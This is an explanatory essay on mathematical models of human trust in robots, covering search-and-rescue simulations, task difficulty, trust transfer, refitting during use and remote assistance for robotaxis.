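The more reliable the robots, the more trust they gained. The unreliable robots ended with the most trust mainly because they started 50 points ahead of the most reliable ones. A more useful test would have let people work with robots that were 90% reliable and then cut their reliability to 40%, but the simulation has no such change. Kalluri acknowledges that real teams learn and adapt in ways that the model leaves out.

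### A search that runs out of survivors

The task environment can change without outside intervention. In the search task, each person found leaves fewer to look for, so the rate of finds must eventually fall, however good the robots are.

Suppose the robots always have a 10% chance per minute of finding each survivor who is still missing. The next table shows Williams and colleagues' performance measure, calculated from the average result with a 120-second memory window. Rates are in survivors per minute.

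| Minute | Found so far | Recent rate | Half the average rate | Performance $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.3 | 2.08 | 1.23 | +0.85 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 1.23 | 0.98 | +0.25 |
| 15 | 23.8 | 0.72 | 0.79 | −0.07 |
| 20 | 26.4 | 0.43 | 0.66 | −0.23 |

Performance drops below the reference level during the fourteenth minute, when the robots have already found about 23 of the 30 people. From then on, the model treats the robots as performing poorly, although they are just as able as they were at the start.

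The model for the pessimistic cluster then predicts that trust will fall. From a starting value of 50, a supervisor's modelled trust reaches about 88 by the time performance crosses the reference level. Five minutes later it has fallen to about 78, with half of that loss in the first minute. Because the published coefficients are rounded, the true drop could be twice as large or absent. The population model errs in the opposite direction. Its upward drift keeps trust rising by 1.3 points per minute in the twentieth minute, and trust would rise almost as fast if the robots really had deteriorated.

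A real supervisor might see that few survivors are left and not hold the slower pace against the robots. The one-line rule can include her if we add a number $a$, the share of any shortfall that she blames on the surroundings:

$$T[k+1] = T[k] + g\,(1-a)\,D[k]$$

Let her trust be 70 after the first five minutes, and let the gain $g$ be 1 point per survivor. She expects each five-minute step to match the average of the earlier ones. The robots find 41% of the missing people in every step, but their results fall further and further behind the early ones:

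| Minutes | Still missing at the start | Found | Expected | Trust if $a = 0$ | Trust if $a = 0.5$ | Trust if $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 30.0 | 12.3 | – | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 5–10 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 65 | 67 | 70 |
| 10–15 | 10.5 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 59 | 65 | 70 |
| 15–20 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 54 | 62 | 70 |

A supervisor who blames the robots for everything loses 16 points, and one who blames only the surroundings loses none.

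Researchers who study a single kind of search can't tell from the shortfalls whether a supervisor is forgiving or just unresponsive. The equation contains only the product $g(1-a)$, so a supervisor with a gain of 1 who blames the surroundings for half the shortfall loses exactly as much trust as one with a gain of 0.5 who blames the robots for all of it. But if the robots broke down in plain view on a clear day with many people still missing, the first supervisor would have nothing else to blame and would lose twice as much trust as the second. A model fitted to ordinary searches could therefore predict other ordinary searches well and still be badly wrong about the breakdown.

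A supervisor can allow for the surroundings only if she knows about them. If she doesn't know that 30 people are missing, a nearly finished search looks the same to her as a failing one. A counter showing that 26 of the 30 have been found would help her tell them apart. The volunteers' trust reports do not show whether they blamed the robots or the surroundings.

### A harder environment, a changed robot and a changed supervisor

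A shortage of survivors makes the robots' task harder. A software update can change the robots themselves, and practice or fatigue can change the supervisor. Each of these breaks a different assumption:

| What changes | Assumption it breaks | Mistake the model is likely to make |
|---|---|---|
| The environment becomes harder | The same performance always reflects the same ability | It treats bad conditions as a bad robot |
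| The robot changes | Old results are good evidence of present ability | It judges the new version by the old one's record |
| The supervisor learns or tires | Her coefficients stay the same | It predicts how she used to react |

Suppose the robot has succeeded in 180 of 200 tasks when a faulty update cuts its success rate from 90% to 60%. In the Beta model with equal weights, and ignoring the initial counts, trust would still be 84% after 50 more tasks. In a model with the carry-over of 0.92 that Mangalindan and Srivastava estimated, only 1.5% of the earlier tasks' influence would remain by then. Discounting old evidence this quickly is better after an update but worse if nothing has changed, because the old evidence is still good. Neither model has an input for the announcement of the update, which might change a supervisor's trust before the new version has done anything.

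Supervisors cannot always tell whether to blame the robot or the environment for a failure. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that these Waymo cars were recalled after several incidents in which they drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A closed ramp is a change in the environment, but roadworks are an ordinary part of driving, so it is reasonable to trust a car less if it cannot cope with them. Similarly, a supervisor who blames the fog for every failure that happens in it may be right about the robots' general ability and still leave them to work when she should step in. Her decision should depend on how well they work in the fog and whether she would do any better.

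The coefficients should also change with experience. Since trust becomes more stable with practice, a gain estimated from someone's first morning with the robots will probably be too high a few months later.

Fatigue could alter the coefficients within a day, so a model fitted to someone in the first hour of a shift may not describe the same person in the last hour. Aurora (2026), a company that runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Tesla told him that its assistants typically do 7.5 hours of active work.

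### Difficulty and a second task as inputs

One remedy is to include the difficulty of each task in the model. In Mangalindan and Srivastava's grocery-shelf experiment, each participant had 30 items with a clear path and 30 with an obstructed path, in random order. The robot succeeded in 96% of its attempts at the clear items and 75% of its attempts at the obstructed ones. It asked for help with 10% of the clear items and 30% of the obstructed ones. Participants rated their trust on an 11-point scale after every trial.

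The ball they had to follow at the same time also moved at two speeds, which the researchers varied independently of the obstacles. Tracking scores averaged 89% with the slow ball and 82% with the fast one.

The fitted model multiplies present trust by 0.92 and then adds an amount that depends on what happened:

| Event | Clear path | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | +0.76 | +0.78 |
| Robot fails | −0.38 | −0.43 |
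| Robot asks for help | +0.26 | +0.52 |

An interruption by the participant adds −0.12 in either case.

If people blamed the obstacle for a failure, they should lose less trust when an obstacle was present. The estimates show a slightly larger loss instead, but the difference of 0.05 means very little. With 11 participants, the robot would have failed on only about 12 unobstructed items in the whole experiment.

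Difficulty has a larger effect on requests for help, which add twice as much when an obstacle is in the way. That makes sense, since a robot that needs help with an easy item does not look very capable. But a positive number in the table does not always mean that trust rises, because the carry-over removes 8% of trust in every trial. An event that adds $B$ raises trust only if

$$0.92\,T + B > T \quad\Rightarrow\quad T < \frac{B}{0.08}$$

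A request for help therefore raises trust only when trust is below 6.5 if the item is obstructed, or below about 3.3 if the item is clear. Average trust ratings were close to 7 for much of the experiment. Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that requests can repair trust. Their estimates support this for people with low trust, but the same request would lower the trust of someone at 8.

The model also lowers trust in the robot when the environment is hard, even though it accounts for difficulty. Suppose the robot attempts every item and nobody interrupts it. If every item has a clear path, the average event adds 0.96 × 0.76 − 0.04 × 0.38 = 0.71, and trust settles at about 8.9. If every item is obstructed, the average event adds 0.75 × 0.78 − 0.25 × 0.43 = 0.48, and trust settles at about 6.0. Rearranging the shelves can therefore lower trust in the same robot by nearly 3 points. If a person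 excused every failure caused by an obstacle, her trust would settle at 7.3. This is still below 8.9 because an excused failure adds nothing to trust, while the carry-over keeps reducing it.

With a second task, the model must also account for how much attention the supervisor can spare. People interrupted the robot in 9.5% of trials in this experiment, compared with 17.3% in an earlier experiment by the same group without a second task. A model from the earlier experiment would therefore have predicted too many interruptions here, and the difference might have been mistaken for higher trust. The carry-over for engagement is only 0.19, so attention depends mostly on the present trial, while trust builds up over many.

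Mangalindan and Srivastava then used the model to decide when the robot should ask for help. Before each trial, the robot planned five trials ahead, but it took only the first action in the plan. It always went ahead when the item was clear. If the item was obstructed, it asked for help when the person's engagement was below 5 out of 10, or when engagement was high but trust was low. Five new participants worked with this robot and with one that always went ahead. The median score was 65.75 with the planner and 57 without it, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16.

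These results are encouraging, but five people is a very small sample. They don't show that difficulty is a useful input, because the researchers also accounted for difficulty when they worked out that the simpler robot should always go ahead. The planner differed by also tracking trust and engagement. The environment also didn't change in any important way between the two experiments. Half the items were obstructed in both, and the planner treated the chance of an obstacle in future trials as a constant. It also had advance information about whether the next item was obstructed, whereas a robot entering fog may not be able to detect how hard its task has become.

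### Trust transfer between tasks and robots

A supervisor who moves from one job to another does not start from nothing. Trust transfer means that trust earned in one task, or by one robot, affects trust in another. A simple way to write it is

$$T_{\text{new}} = T_0 + s\,(T_{\text{old}} - T_0)$$

where $T_0$ is her trust in an unfamiliar robot and $s$, from 0 to 1, is how similar she thinks the new case is to the old one. Let $T_0$ be 50 and her trust in the search robots be 80. If the robots move to a similar region, with an $s$ of 0.9, she starts at 77. If they switch from searching to carrying the injured, with an $s$ of 0.3, she starts at 59. The numbers are invented, but they show why a model that simply carries 80 over to the new job may be far off at the start.

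The same equation can describe an updated robot. With $s = 1$, the update makes no difference to the supervisor, and with $s = 0$, she treats the new version as a robot she has never worked with. It is hard to know $s$ before she has worked with the new version. She may not judge similarity by the software, since a new voice could seem like a bigger change to her than a new navigation system.

In the drone survey by Xie and colleagues, overall trust was not enough to predict what people let the drone do in a new task. A transfer model may therefore do better if it treats perceived capability and risk-taking separately. Someone who thinks a drone is skilful but reckless might let it make a map and not send it near a fire.

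Trust scores before and after a change of task are not enough to measure how much trust transfers. In the experiment by Naderi and colleagues, average trust was about 65 before the robot had done anything and about 65 again at the start of the second task, after a success, a failure and an apology. We can't tell from these averages whether the students carried their trust over in full or started afresh with their usual level of trust in a new situation.

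In 2020, Soh and colleagues published a model of how trust transfers across several tasks. Williams and colleagues cite it, but their model has no link between tasks.

### Refitting the model during use

Another remedy is to keep updating the model while the supervisor works, re-estimating its coefficients as well as the supervisor's trust. When Mangalindan and Srivastava tested their planner, they used a program called a particle filter instead of trust ratings. It kept many guesses about the person's trust and engagement and gave more weight to those that fitted her interventions and tracking score. The estimates changed from trial to trial, but the coefficients from the first experiment stayed the same. If she had become more sensitive to failures, the filter would still have used the old sensitivity.

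Bhat and colleagues refit their model during use, after every five houses, so the method is practical when people report their trust after every result. In the search task, people report their trust only once every 45 seconds, so it would take four and a half minutes to collect six reports, the minimum needed to fit the switched model's six coefficients. By then, the robots in the depletion example have found more than a third of the survivors.

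Refitting can also make a model's predictions worse. Suppose the finding rate drops because few survivors are left, and the supervisor, who knows this, keeps her trust at 70. Because performance fell and her trust did not, refitting reduces her gain to almost zero. If the robots then break down, the refitted model will predict almost no loss of trust, which is less accurate than what it would have predicted before refitting.

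Frequent refitting cannot solve this problem without separate information about the surroundings, such as the number of people still missing or the visibility in the search area. The supervisor could supply some of it. When she reports a loss of trust, the screen could prompt her to say whether the robots or the conditions were to blame. This would take a second or two and would record the reason, which a plain "trust down" report leaves out, although people do not always know why they have changed their minds.

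### When a stable model is good enough

For short tasks that people repeat under much the same conditions, a stable model is often the better choice. It needs little data, and researchers can see what each coefficient does. Fitting a separate version of the switched model for each combination of three kinds of weather and two kinds of terrain would give each person 36 coefficients instead of six, and Williams and colleagues' individual models already seemed to overfit. If the larger model fits noise, it may do worse than a simple one that leaves out weather and terrain.

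Kalluri also reports figures from a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues that seem to support leaving the environment out. The correlation with trust was 0.60 for robot performance and only 0.17 for features of the task. But a harder task can also lower trust by making the robot perform worse, and a model that includes only performance will attribute that loss of trust to the robot. The low correlation is a good reason to start with performance, but it is weak evidence that the cause of poor performance doesn't matter.

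Fixed coefficients are reasonable in a warehouse where the shelves and robots are the same every day, though the researchers would still need to check them after an update or a change of layout. They are harder to justify in a search, because even in the simplest version each find changes the environment.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxis work in an environment that keeps changing, and people help them remotely. Waymo expanded from six US cities in February 2026 to 15 by August. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), its cars kept meeting new situations they had no script for.

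Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) says the company has 70 remote assistants for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per person, and denies that they continuously monitor any vehicles. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* gave the same figures in February but reported that the assistants monitored the vehicles. Watching that many cars for signs of trouble would be very demanding supervisory control.

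According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey from the same day, a car in an ambiguous situation sends a request for information, which the software passes to an available assistant with the right training. The assistant might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the suggestion. The assistant then returns to a common pool and may next help a different car. Waymo writes that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

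The letter does not show how much the assistants trust the cars, and we can't infer it from the staffing. In the search task, the supervisor decides when to step in, so her interventions may reflect distrust. At Waymo, the car starts the exchange, so an assistant would receive the same requests however much she trusted the cars.

The letter doesn't give the number of requests either. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies 14 questions, including how often people intervene, and Markey said that none of the companies disclosed this, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Aurora replied that the frequency varies. The staffing figures are consistent with a wide range of request rates. Waymo's 400,000 trips per week work out to 34 trips for each hour that an assistant is on duty. If every trip produced one request and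 each took an assistant 20 seconds, the requests would fill only about 11 minutes of the hour.

Waymo writes that requests per mile have fallen, and it credits improvements to its software. Fewer requests are not evidence that the assistants trust the cars more, because the cars might have become more capable, or Waymo might have changed how uncertain a car must be before it requests help.

Some remote assistants do make a choice that resembles reliance. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, told Markey that its assistants can approve driving choices the vehicle proposes that may go beyond its pre-approved behaviour. The share of proposals they approve before and after a software update or a move to a new city would measure reliance much better than the number of cars per person. Researchers would still need to know how risky each proposal was, and to ask the assistants how much they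 trusted the car.
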